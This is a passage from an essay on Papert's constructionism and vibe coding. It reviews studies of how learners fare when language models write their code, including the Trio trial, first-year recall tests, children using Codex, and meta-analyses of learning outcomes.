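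A good model often makes that unnecessary because it can guess. Most people who ask for a drawing twice as big probably want its height and width doubled, so doubling both will usually satisfy them. When the guess is right, Pamela doesn't find out that her request had two meanings. In Logo she would have had to type a number. She might have typed 200 without thinking about area either, but she would have known she had doubled the sides, and the size of the result might have surprised her.

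Lewis asked GPT-4 for a cube with buttons to rotate it around the x, y and z axes. In the first version, the axes turned with the cube. Lewis wanted them to stay fixed but hadn't specified that. He noticed the difference when he pressed the buttons and explained it in one more sentence, and the next version kept the axes fixed.

That sentence was easy for a computer scientist, but beginners often can't come up with an equivalent. Karen Brennan, who taught a six-week vibe-coding course to 92 students at Harvard's school of education, saw some of them get stuck in what she calls "frustrated loops". As she explains in the Harvard Gazette's *'Vibe coding' may offer insight into our AI future* (2026), the model would produce something not quite right or too generic, and the student could not fully say what was wrong or what to change. Students who knew some computer science or design got further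 because they could describe what they wanted more explicitly.

*Managing Uncertainty in Teacher Vibe Coding* (Lin and Zou, 2026) found a similar difference between teachers and expert developers. The experts reduced ambiguity by narrowing the requirements, splitting the software into parts they could test, and automating the tests. The teachers relied on what they knew about teaching and about the problems in their classrooms. That knowledge helps a teacher decide what to build, but it doesn't help her notice which details she has left open. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) also suggests that asking for software in plain English takes skill in both computer science and writing.

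### How students vibe code

Geng and colleagues recorded students building software with an AI that wrote the code. They trained nine students from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced course in software engineering to use Replit, a website for building software by chatting with an AI. Each student then had an hour to make a web application for managing a personal budget, while thinking aloud. The researchers labelled all 1,830 actions in the recordings.

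| What the students did | Number of actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used or tested the running application | 1,164 | 63.6% |
| Wrote a prompt | 377 | 20.6% |
| Managed the process, such as accepting a change | 154 | 8.4% |
| Read or edited code or logs | 135 | 7.4% |

Of the 135 actions involving code or logs, 122 were reading and 13 were edits, or about one edit per 140 actions of all kinds. These numbers are low partly because Replit hides the code unless the user asks for it. A button click and several minutes of careful reading each count as one action, so reading probably took up more of the hour than its 7% share of actions.

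The students tested constantly but rarely tried unusual inputs. They tried something a typical user would do in 1,067 cases and an odd input, such as a negative number or an empty field, in only 26. Nobody wrote a unit test, a small piece of code that automatically checks another piece. Geng and colleagues point out that many students were still struggling with basic features, so they may never have reached the point where unusual inputs were worth trying.

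About 61% of the prompts were attempts to get something fixed. The students writing them were still in the building loop, seeing gaps and asking for repairs, but they differed in how much of the problem they diagnosed themselves. On average, 29% of an introductory student's prompts amounted to little more than "it's still not working", compared with 8% for the advanced students. Seven of the ten advanced students wrote at least one prompt that pointed to a particular part of the code, compared with one of the nine introductory students. One of those seven advanced students asked about a specific line.

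Four of the 19 started the whole project over, three of them mainly to make things simpler for the AI. One had asked for "way too many things" at once and couldn't tell what was causing the trouble, and another decided to take one task at a time. Pamela used the same strategy when she split her house into a square and a triangle, and these students came to it without writing any code.

Reports on younger learners are less detailed but fit the same pattern. GamesBeat's *New research reveals trade-off behind AI vibe coding tools* describes a study of Chinese children aged 7 to 11 who made games with AI, without giving their number. The children spent most of their time testing and rarely looked at the code. When something broke, they had the model regenerate the script or gave up on the approach instead of tracing the fault. Kanye Wang, one of the researchers, worries that "does it run?" is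 replacing "how does it work?", but he thinks the same tools could deepen understanding if children had to explain the code or edit it by hand.

*Vibe Coding, Gatekeeping, and Learning to Program with ChatGPT* studied a small after-school group of high-school students without coding experience, who had more trouble. They first asked ChatGPT for a chess game, then could change its rules or make another game. The first results excited them, but then the code often failed, ChatGPT misinterpreted their requests, and later versions lost features that had worked. Afterward, some students thought programming was easier than they had expected, and others thought it was more complicated.

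Adults who don't program seem to check the AI's code least. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of people who vibe code, the only respondents who said they never check the code before using it were non-developers. About 45% of professionals said they always check, but people may exaggerate how careful they are, so the true figure could be lower.

The results of the student studies also depend on how good the models were. Geng and colleagues' participants spent so many prompts on repairs because Replit kept giving them applications that didn't work. A current agent would probably produce a simple budget application with far fewer faults. The session would go more smoothly, but students would see fewer gaps and have less to diagnose.

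### A new material for making things

Some of Papert's closest followers are enthusiastic about language models writing the code. They think learners still construct things, but at a higher level, with the model as a new material.

Mitchel Resnick's group at MIT developed Scratch, a language in which children program by snapping coloured blocks together. He told Baxter, in *'Learn to code' is dead*, that his "ultimate goals have never been specifically about coding". He wants to help young people become creative, curious, caring and collaborative, and a child could become all of these while a model writes the code. But Resnick (2025), in *La inteligencia artificial generativa y el aprendizaje creativo*, argues that we should first decide what kind of education we want for children, and then design the technology to suit it. Huang (2025), in *Explorations in AI and Creative Learning*, a thesis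 Resnick supervised, describes one attempt to do this, a tool that lets people create and tinker with Scratch projects by typing requests.

Gary Stager, an educator who maintains an archive of Papert's work, gave Claude Code a 1980s book by his friend Brian Silverman and asked for a web version. The book, *The Phantom Fishtank*, came with software for experimenting with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Stager recounts in Constructing Modern Knowledge's *AI Fuels My Imagination* that he had working software in a minute or two. He now hopes to make such software for children without depending on companies that may not survive. He also asks why anyone who is happy for a six-year-old to make a dinosaur out of cereal boxes would object if the dinosaur could tell jokes.

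The *Phantom Fishtank* story is a good argument for giving children more things to explore. A child who changes the rules of a cellular automaton and watches what happens is experimenting with a mathematical idea, and it makes little difference to her who wrote the software. The story is a weaker argument for having beginners build this way, because Stager had fifty years' experience of making things with computers and a very good specification in Silverman's book, which explained the rules.

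In *Constructionism and AI*, Kahn and Winters (2021) recall that Ken Kahn suggested in 1977 that pupils could make things by interacting with AI programs, as well as by programming AI themselves. He hoped that children who did AI projects would think explicitly about how they solve problems and so become better at describing their thoughts. Stager has since published Kahn's book about AI and "the amplification of human creativity".

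Hsu (2025), in *From Programming to Prompting*, turns the idea into a teaching framework called constructionist prompting. In this framework, a learner practises abstraction (picking out what matters in a problem) when she works out what to ask for. She is debugging when she revises a prompt after a bad answer, and iterating when she keeps revising until she gets what she wants. Hsu presents this as a theory for others to test. One weak point is algorithmic thinking, which Hsu describes as designing a step-by-step procedure and counts among the skills learners should develop. Pamela's one-sentence request contained no procedure, and the model supplied all the steps.

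Brennan makes what may be the best practical case for using these tools. She says you often have to build something to understand it, and that people can now build things very quickly. The tools also let a learner look at the code and ask for an explanation at any level, even one for a first grader. But learners don't seem to do this much unless someone asks them to. In Geng and colleagues' recordings, only 12 of 377 prompts asked the AI to explain or clarify anything.

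All of these people can appeal to Papert, who valued programming for the ideas it taught rather than as a goal in itself. He wrote in *Mindstorms* that the Logo environments of the 1970s were too primitive to be his proposal for the future of education. But this defence works only if programming with a model teaches ideas too. A child can ask for a house without using any geometry. If she asks for a row of houses, each two-thirds as tall as the one before, she has to think about ratios, and she may be surprised at how quickly the houses shrink. Whether she learns mathematics therefore depends much more on the project than it did with the Turtle, where she had to work with angles whatever she drew.

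In an older interview with Edutopia, Resnick compared coding to writing, which schools teach to everyone because it helps people organise their thoughts and express their ideas. A pupil can get a good essay from a model without organising her thoughts. If coding is like writing in this respect, the same should be true of a program.

### What the code itself may have taught

Critics can argue that working in a precise language was what taught the child, so a pupil who no longer has to use one loses the learning too. The closest scholarly defence of this view is McCormack and Krol's *Does AI Herald the End of Creative Coding?* (2026), which discusses artists who make images and other works by programming. McCormack and Krol say these artists' ideas can't be separated from the coding, so a coding agent doesn't free them to concentrate on ideas. Code is to these artists what clay is to a potter.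 They rarely start with a finished idea; they try something, the code produces a result they hadn't expected, and the idea changes. A prompt is a specification, so its writer has to know already what she wants and be able to put it into words.

A vibe coder can reply that she also goes back and forth, because she sees what the model has made and changes her mind, as several of Geng and colleagues' students did when they started again. McCormack and Krol accept that working with agents may become a creative practice of its own, and that experienced artists may benefit greatly from it for a while. They are writing about art, not learning, and they think that having to describe things in words may not be an obstacle in engineering. Their argument gives a reason to expect that something changes when a child no longer writes the code, but no evidence of how much the child would lose.

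Papert's comparison of Logo with living in France supports the critics better, though not for every kind of code. Lewis compares his one-sentence request for the bee with the tutorial for Hands, a language researchers had carefully designed for non-programmers. The tutorial spends more than ten pages on concepts such as cards with "name boxes" and "value boxes" before the user can make the same program. A child who skips these boxes misses little mathematics, but in Logo she would miss the geometry she learns by using FORWARD and RIGHT.

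A teacher could perhaps keep the geometry without Logo by having pupils describe the Turtle's path to a model in English. But Logo also carries out mistakes exactly, which is hard to reproduce this way. The pupil who approved the faulty POLYGON command did so because she expected turns of 60 degrees in a triangle. If she types REPEAT 3 [FORWARD 100 RIGHT 60], she gets an open shape and can see that something is wrong with her idea. If she tells a model to draw a triangle by going forward 100 and turning right 60 degrees, three times, it may change the angle to 120, so that she gets her triangle and still believes the turns are 60 degrees.

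This seems to be the most serious version of the critics' worry, and it is consistent with Papert's view that programming was never the goal. The pupil needs something that does what she said rather than what she meant, so that she can discover the difference. A programming language does this automatically. A model might do it if a teacher or tool designer instructed it to follow the pupil's directions literally, but companies have a strong incentive to build products that give her the triangle she meant to draw.

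### A model that makes mistakes

A fallible model might still keep the learner thinking. Rismanchian and Doroudi argue in *Learning by Co-constructing with Stupid (but Useful) Generative AI* that the weaknesses of language models make them poor tutors but good partners for construction. Models sometimes invent things, struggle to work out what a pupil has misunderstood, and can produce material that they can't reliably answer questions about. These faults are serious in a tutor, whose pupils have to trust what they hear, but they do less harm when the pupil's job is to correct the model. The child then programs the computer, as Papert envisioned.

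Their main example comes from the Turtle. They gave GPT-4V, a model that could process images, a picture of an eight-pointed star and asked for code to draw it. The program it wrote drew a star with nine points. At each point it turned the Turtle by

turn = 180 − 180/*n* degrees,

where *n* is the number of points. With nine points the turn is 160 degrees, and nine such turns add up to 1,440 degrees, or exactly four full circles, so the star closes. A pupil would naturally try to fix the program by changing the 9 to an 8. This doesn't work. The turn becomes 157.5 degrees, and eight of them make three and a half circles. The Turtle finishes facing backwards, and the star doesn't close.

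The rule works for every odd number of points and fails for every even one, because the *n* turns in an *n*-pointed star would add up to 180 × (*n* − 1) degrees. That is a whole number of circles only when *n* is odd. An eight-pointed star needs turns of 135 degrees, which add up to three circles. A pupil who worked this out would have learned at least as much from the faulty program as from writing her own. But she would need to know that the turns must add up to whole circles, or have a teacher who could help her see it.

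In the other example, Rismanchian and Doroudi asked ChatGPT for code to draw a sheep. The result had roughly the right parts in the wrong places, with the ears and legs separated from the body. A beginner might find it daunting to draw a sheep from scratch, but she can see what is wrong with this one and move a leg. One of the researchers then edited the code to draw a better sheep. They don't report that any child has done this. A beginner needs mistakes she can fix, and an unreliable model won't necessarily make that kind. The model that the high-school students used for the chess game made plenty of mistakes, and the students mostly couldn't fix them.

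The argument also gets weaker as models improve. The best model originally solved only 20% of the Turtle problems in Rismanchian and Doroudi's collection. By the time they wrote, OpenAI's newer o4-mini, from April 2025, could draw the eight-pointed star but failed on the next pattern they tried. They accept that models may one day be good enough to be welcome as expert tutors, and recommend their approach until then.

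Beginners won't be able to learn from a model's mistakes in simple drawings for much longer, and the most useful mistakes will probably go first. A beginner can easily see a detached leg and learn from it, but so can an agent that runs the program and looks at the picture find it. The mistakes that remain are likely to be harder to see, like the wrong angle in the POLYGON command, and a learner who has seen only correct programs for weeks has little reason to look for them.

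Papert's own work offers a way around this, which is to use deliberate faults. Rismanchian and Doroudi describe a 1970 paper in which Papert and Cynthia Solomon suggested having children study programs that played Nim, a game of picking up matchsticks, with varying degrees of skill. The children would classify the programs' bad moves by how stupid they were. A teacher today can likewise take correct code and add a fault that suits the class, however good the model is.

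Pamela's bug came from how she had imagined the Turtle moving, so finding it taught her something about her own thinking, which mattered to Papert. A pupil who repairs a fault planted in the model's sheep can still learn about geometry and debugging, but the misplaced leg doesn't come from anything she believed.

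## What learners take away when a model writes the code

A language model spares a learner most of the mistakes that Pamela learned from. To measure how this affects learning, researchers assign the same task to people with and without a model, then test everyone without it. Studies of schoolchildren, students and working programmers have found effects ranging from a large loss to a moderate gain.

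### An unfamiliar library

The closest test of Papert's idea is Shen and Tamkin's trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can do several things at once, such as counting seconds while it waits for data to arrive. Writing one requires some ideas that ordinary Python doesn't.

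Shen and Tamkin randomly divided the participants into two groups of 26. After a short warm-up, everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. They had to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, then write code that fetches records and handles any that are missing. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web. One group also had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write a complete and correct solution if asked. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could.

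Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The questions covered the concepts behind Trio, what a piece of code does, and what is wrong with a piece of code. Nobody had to write code, because Shen and Tamkin didn't want syntax errors to affect the scores.

Participants with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary of the trial by Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the work. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations (*d*). If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant with the assistant did worse than about 77% of those without it. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in a hundred such trials (*p* = 0.01).

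The published figures for the gap in quiz scores are slightly inconsistent. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 17%, which matches average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, but they also report it as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is 15.4%. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows an average of about 65% for the group without the assistant, which fits the smaller figure. Both percentages are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, the group with the assistant scored about a quarter lower.

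The assistant saved participants little time. Those who used it finished in about 23 minutes on average and those without it in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. It did help people finish, since four of the 26 participants without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

### Why this bears on Papert

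The Logo studies mostly tested whether programming improves some other skill, such as planning. This trial tests whether people learn the ideas in a program by getting it to work themselves, which was Papert's explanation of how Pamela learned geometry. Almost everyone finished with the same working programs, but the control group had to go through the whole building loop, while the other group could skip most of it.

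Trio is a good subject for such a test because some of its errors come directly from misunderstanding its main ideas. A beginner might write this:

```
async def main():
    trio.sleep(1)
    print("One second has passed")
```

The program prints the message immediately, although it looks as if it waits a second first. Calling `trio.sleep(1)` without `await` only prepares the wait, and Python warns that the program never awaited it. Someone who works out that the line should be `await trio.sleep(1)` has learned what `await` is for, which is the idea the quiz covered.

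The median participant encountered three errors in the control group and one in the group with the assistant. The control group also encountered many more errors related to Trio itself. When Shen and Tamkin broke the quiz down by type of question, they found the largest gap between the groups in debugging and the smallest in reading code. We would expect this if people learn to debug by fixing their own errors, since both groups had read Trio code but the control group had repaired more of it. However, the researchers hadn't planned this breakdown, so the result is tentative and worth testing again.

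The trial also can't separate the effect of making errors from the effect of everything else the control group did. Those participants spent more time actively writing code, which might have helped them even if they had made no mistakes. They were also adults doing set tasks for about an hour for a flat fee of $150, whereas Papert's children chose what to build.

Some errors teach learners nothing about the subject and aren't worth keeping. In the last of four pilot studies, participants without AI lost a lot of time to ordinary Python, such as how to format a string, and only 60% of them finished both tasks. For the main trial, Shen and Tamkin added hints about these points, in effect removing by hand the errors that a helpful model would remove. A teacher who lets pupils use a model could also aim to remove only these errors, but the model won't separate them from the useful ones on its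 own.

Anthropic's summary describes the participants as "mostly junior", but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more, and only four for less than four years. They were new to Trio but were not novice programmers. The control group had the higher average at every level of experience, so the result doesn't depend on whether the participants count as junior. But the trial provides no direct evidence about people who are just learning loops and variables. Using a model might reduce a beginner's learning more, because she knows less that would help her understand its code, or less, if she would have got stuck writing everything herself.

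### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 participants who had the assistant into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | What the participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked it questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
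| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts, and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then had the assistant write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the assistant to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

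The four people in the last row often saw that their programs didn't do what they wanted, but they relied on the assistant to find out why. They scored lowest and took longest. The seven people who asked only about concepts also met many errors, but they diagnosed them without help and scored about as well as the control group. If these differences are real, learners gain little from seeing that a program is wrong unless they also work out why. The Logo teachers saw something similar in pupils who kept adjusting a drawing until it looked right.

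Retyping the assistant's code didn't seem to help either. Participants who retyped it scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it.

But nobody assigned participants to these patterns, so the table can't show that a pattern causes a score. A participant who already half understands asynchronous programming can ask a good conceptual question, while one who is lost may not know what to do except paste in the error message. Their scores would then differ even if the assistant had taught neither of them anything. The groups are also tiny, so one unusual person can greatly change the average of a group of two or four.

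These results don't show that people who use an assistant well lose nothing by it. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the control group's 67%, but it is unfair to compare the more successful half of one group with the whole of the other. The more successful half of the control group presumably scored well above 67%. Anthropic also says in its summary that the patterns do not establish a causal link.

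Of the 25 participants whose recordings Shen and Tamkin had, 21 asked the assistant for at least one explanation, and only 16 had it generate any code. The students whom Geng and colleagues recorded vibe coding rarely asked for explanations, and a group that delegated as freely as they did might have shown a larger loss. One participant in the Trio trial wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy", and regretted not reading the introduction and the examples more closely.

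### What first-year students could recall

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested much less experienced programmers. Their 55 participants were first-year computer science students at an Australian university, nearly all with a year or less of experience in C. Each had 30 minutes to complete three short C programs. The researchers gave 29 students ChatGPT and the other 26 Google search with its AI features turned off.

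The students answered ten questions about the tasks straight afterwards and the same ten again 48 hours later, without seeing their code.

| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programs | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code they called their own | 45% | 81% |
| Time spent on the programs | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |

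Judged only by their programs, the students with ChatGPT would have seemed well ahead, but they recalled less, by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is close to the gap in the Trio trial. The difference hardly changed over the two days, so they seem to have taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

Recall is narrower than learning, though. For the first question, students had to write out a line of code from their own submission, and 85% of the search group did so accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. That is a large gap, but a programmer who can't remember a line she wrote may still be able to write a better one later. Other questions covered general programming concepts and how the programs should handle unusual inputs, which matter more than recall. Nobody had to write a new program, so the quiz doesn't measure transfer. It also favours students who typed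 the code themselves, since those who pasted an answer may never have looked at the line they were supposed to remember.

The search group may also have remembered more because they looked at the material for longer. They spent about 50% longer on the programs overall and nearly twice as long on the hardest one. Bergh and Vassar say their data can't separate the two explanations. In the Trio trial, both groups took about the same time, so the participants with the assistant must have learned less per minute.

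The ChatGPT group's averages also combine different ways of using the tool. Fifteen of the 29 students pasted in the instructions or the starter code and accepted what came back, while the other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. One student asked it for questions and hints instead of solutions, as teachers often recommend. The conversation became circular and contradictory, and the student ran out of time on the second program.

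### Young beginners who lost nothing

An earlier trial with much younger learners gives the best reason to doubt that a loss is inevitable. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught Python in ten sessions over three weeks to 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never programmed in a text-based language. They matched the learners by their scores on a test of Scratch, then gave half of them Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned a typed request into code.

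While they had Codex, those learners scored 80% on the tasks that asked them to write a program, compared with 44% for the others, and they got further through the course. The day after the lessons ended, everyone took a test without Codex. The Codex group scored 61.3% on writing programs and the others 62.9%. On changing existing programs, the scores were 59.7% and 59.3%. A week later, the Codex group was ahead on both kinds of task, by 9 and 13 percentage points, but differences of that size could be due to chance in groups this small.

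When these learners used Codex, they submitted its code unchanged about half the time. Codex could have done most of the work for them, since it solved 41 of the 45 tasks when the researchers gave it the descriptions word for word.

But after each program, the children had to change it, without Codex, to do something slightly different. A learner who had pasted in a loop would find out a few minutes later if she didn't understand it. The Codex group encountered fewer errors than the other group on the writing tasks, about 1.3 per task against 2.2, but on the modification tasks both groups encountered a little over one per task. The researchers also checked each program and returned the faulty ones with comments. So the children delegated half of the building loop's first step, then went through a full loop themselves with a tutor.

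Prior knowledge seems to have mattered too. Among learners who did well on the Scratch test, those with Codex scored 86% on writing programs a week later, compared with 63% for those without it. Among learners who did poorly on the test, the scores were 34% with Codex and 36% without it. The learners who did well already knew what a loop was and could use Codex to see how to write one in Python. Each of these four groups had fewer than 20 learners, and 21 of the 90 children who began the course did not complete the study, so the pattern needs confirming.

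The small groups also weaken the claim that the learners lost nothing. By a rough calculation, the day-after result on writing programs is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.5 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.4. The Trio trial is similarly imprecise, and its true effect could be as small as 0.2. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest.

### What the meta-analyses found

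*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of learning to program, with 1,069 participants in total. On average, people who had learned with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on exams than people who had learned without it (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47). The interval is compatible with a small loss, no effect or a moderate gain.

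The average combines studies that tested people differently. In three of them, the AI group could still use AI during the exam and had an advantage of 0.76, but an exam taken with a model's help doesn't show what a student has learned. In the other seven, nobody could use AI during the exam, and the difference was −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24.

Similarly, an earlier meta-analysis that Bergh and Vassar cite found that students with AI finished programming tasks faster and scored higher on them, but showed no significant advantage in learning.

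Although the average effect was near zero, AI probably helped learners in some courses and set them back in others, because the results that Maier and colleagues combined varied far more than chance would explain. The only factor they found that explained any of this variation was whether learners could use AI in the exam. Neither the length of the course nor whether the learners were at school or university explained it, but with only 11 results to compare, the analysis would have missed all but very large differences. Six of the ten studies were also not properly randomised. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about agents that write, run and test a program before the learner looks at it.

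### Handing over the effort

The usual explanation for a loss in learning is cognitive offloading, or letting a tool do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. Writing down a phone number is a harmless example. Offloading does harm when people hand over work they would have learned from.

After each program, Bergh and Vassar's students rated its difficulty and their mental effort on nine-point scales. Both groups found the later programs harder. Between the first and third programs, reported effort rose by about 2.3 points in the search group and about 1.1 in the ChatGPT group. The students with ChatGPT noticed that the problems were getting harder but didn't have to work much harder to solve them. The researchers also measured pupils and heartbeats, which can indicate effort, and found no clear difference, but they lost so much of these data that the result is weak evidence.

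Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the idea into a mathematical model. It concerns students who read about a topic and write an essay on it, but one can read "program" for "essay". In the model, a student gains knowledge from both activities:

knowledge = (return on reading × effort spent reading) + (return on writing × effort spent writing)

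A student works partly to learn and partly to produce a good essay. If AI writes the essay, the second reason disappears, and she puts in less effort. But AI can also tutor her, which helps her learn more from what she reads.

Contractor and Reyes illustrate this by setting every constant in the model to 1. A student without AI then puts 2 units of effort into reading and 3 into writing, and ends up with 5 units of knowledge. If she has AI write the essay and uses it for nothing else, each kind of effort falls to 1 and she ends up with 2. If she also uses it as a tutor that doubles what she gets from each unit of reading, she reads more and ends up with 5, the same as without AI. A student who has the same tutor but writes her own essay ends up with 11.

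The numbers are invented, but the model illustrates how better tools can increase the knowledge a student gives up by delegating. A better tutor helps both students, but it helps the one who does her own writing more. If writing a program teaches more than writing an essay, because a programmer can see from her program where she went wrong, programmers have more to lose by delegating than essay writers do.

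Contractor and Reyes's own experiment fits the model fairly well. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay, and allowed about half of them to use AI. Without AI, those allowed to use it earlier scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. Most of the AI users had asked it to explain things. About one in ten used it only to write for them. Their first essays got much better marks than those of students without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later did not.

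That last group was very small and chose its own way of working, as Shen and Tamkin's participants did. Its members started out knowing more about their topics than the students who asked for explanations. So the people who delegate are not necessarily the weaker ones, and it is hard to guess in which direction self-selection distorts the comparison.

Better evidence comes from experiments that give all learners the same AI and steer a randomly chosen group towards doing more of the work themselves. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, in various subjects. In four, the steered learners did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four, in Turkish high-school mathematics, used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld answers. In a fifth, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores didn't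 rise.

The sixth was about programming, and it gives reason not to expect too much from hints. *Knowledge Markers*, a paper on the design of programming courses, summarises it. Patrick Bassner and colleagues had students solve a programming task without AI, with a general-purpose model, or with a tutor called Iris that gives hints without revealing the solution. Both AI groups scored better on the exercise and felt less frustrated, but neither learned more than the students without AI.

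*Knowledge Markers* (2026) concludes that teachers need a simple way to make clear what students should learn from each unit, so that AI helps students learn it, not only finish the task.

### Whole courses

Results from an hour in a laboratory may not hold over a term. Students in a real course have deadlines, but they also have exams to prepare for, and they can notice a week later that they don't understand the work they handed in.

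*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, with 7,200 students in 55 classes. The researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses and randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams without AI, typically on paper, by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 when they compared students.

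The courses were in subjects such as statistics, optimisation and data analysis, not introductory programming. The instructors built coaches that ask questions, tutors that set practice problems, and simulated clients for students to interview, rather than simply handing out a chatbot. Most of them required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. The trial is good evidence that AI can help when a teacher builds the course around it. It couldn't show which designs worked or what happens to students who let a model do the assignments.

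In programming, the evidence from whole courses is thinner. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) compared successive cohorts of one course, from before students had AI to after they were using it heavily, and found no significant change in assignment scores and broadly similar final grades. But students could resubmit each assignment until it passed all the tests, so nearly everyone scored highly every year. Assignment scores could therefore have stayed the same even if students were learning much less.

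*AI Cosmos* (2026), one of two smaller trials that compared different kinds of AI help, randomly assigned 54 people to a structured learning environment, a language model acting as a teacher, or a plain language model. A week later, they attempted two new problems that required variants or combinations of the algorithms they had practised, making this one of the few tests of transfer. The structured environment, where people solved a second problem on each idea with help only when they needed it, produced the largest gains. However, each group had fewer than 20 people, and there was no group that learned without AI.

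*AI literacy over tool design* (2026) followed 33 master's students in data analytics for seven weeks as they used either a coach that limited its hints or any AI they liked. In both groups, students who had made their own rules about when to use AI did better. That may be because the rules helped, or because students who make such rules also study harder.

### Why the results differ

The main trials differ in several ways at once. The table shows the difference in scores on tests taken without AI, in standard deviations. A negative number means the people who had used AI did worse.

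| Trial | Learners | Did AI users also have to work unaided? | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, about an hour | No | −0.74 |
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 first-year students, up to 30 minutes | No | −0.71 at once, −0.77 after 48 hours |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, three weeks | Yes, after every program | −0.05 the next day, +0.28 after a week (writing programs) |
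| Li and colleagues | 7,200 university students, whole terms | In most classes, before getting an answer | +0.26 to +0.32 |

Age is an unlikely explanation, because being young does not protect learners in general. The youngest learners lost nothing, but the Turkish high-school study found that GPT-4 without safeguards could harm students' learning of mathematics.

The pressure to finish probably matters more. Shen and Tamkin told people to hurry and paid them the same however much they learned, which makes delegation attractive. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time and rewarded correct answers on the tests. They also describe a study of Chinese secondary-school pupils who used AI for homework. The pupils who rushed through their homework with AI accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who spent as long on their homework as pupils without AI did just as well in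 the exam.

Some of the difference may also come from what the tests measured. Scores on a quiz about a library, taken half an hour after first using it, depend on how closely people read the documentation. Scores on a test of writing short Python programs, taken after three weeks of lessons, depend on many things besides whether the learner or a model wrote the first draft of each exercise.

The results most plausibly differ because some learners had to work on the code afterwards without the model and others did not. This explanation fits all four rows of the table. It also fits Papert's view, since a learner who must change a program by hand has to work out what its parts do and finds out at once if she is wrong. A teacher could easily act on it, too. But the trials with unaided work also lasted longer and gave learners more human or tailored help, so any of these three differences could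 explain the results.

A fairly simple experiment could separate them. Researchers could repeat the three-week Python course, give every learner a current model, and have only half of them modify each program by hand. If that half did better on a later test, and the other half did worse than a class that had written everything itself, that would show that the unaided work protects learning. The researchers would have to choose the model's role carefully, because Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with coding agents than with a chat assistant. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who used an agent scored much lower on questions about their own programs.

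## How well people understand a program that a coding agent wrote for them

A professional who reads a beginner's Logo program sees at once how it works, but learns no geometry from it. The trials of learning mostly tested knowledge of something more general than the learner's own program, such as the Trio library. A researcher has to ask someone about her own program to find out whether she understands it.

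### Asking people about their own code

Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, did this in an online programming course for working adults in Finland. For one exercise, the students had to write a JavaScript program that launches three rockets. A correct answer could look like this:

```
for (let rocket = 1; rocket <= 3; rocket++) {
  console.log("Launching rocket " + rocket);
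  for (let n = 5; n >= 0; n--) {
    console.log(n);
  }
  console.log("Lift off!");
}
```

For each of three rockets, the program announces the launch, counts down from 5 to 0 and prints "Lift off!". After handing in their programs, the students described in a few words what each loop does. Among the 65 students who answered and whose programs had passed every automatic test, 15 gave a wrong or irrelevant description of the inner loop. A common mistake was to say that this loop prints "Lift off!". If it did, the message would appear 18 times, once for each number in the three countdowns.

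The course ran in autumn 2020, before students could easily get a language model to write such a program. So people who write their own code don't always understand it either.

*Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva, 2021) draws on a model of comprehension that separates knowledge of a program's text, its behaviour when it runs, and its purpose. A student who thinks the rocket program's inner loop prints "Lift off!" may know the program's purpose and remember every line, but is wrong about its behaviour. Researchers therefore use several kinds of question to test comprehension.

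| Measure | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, without the code | What did you call the variable that counts down? | *n* |
| Purpose | What is the inner loop for? | It prints the countdown |
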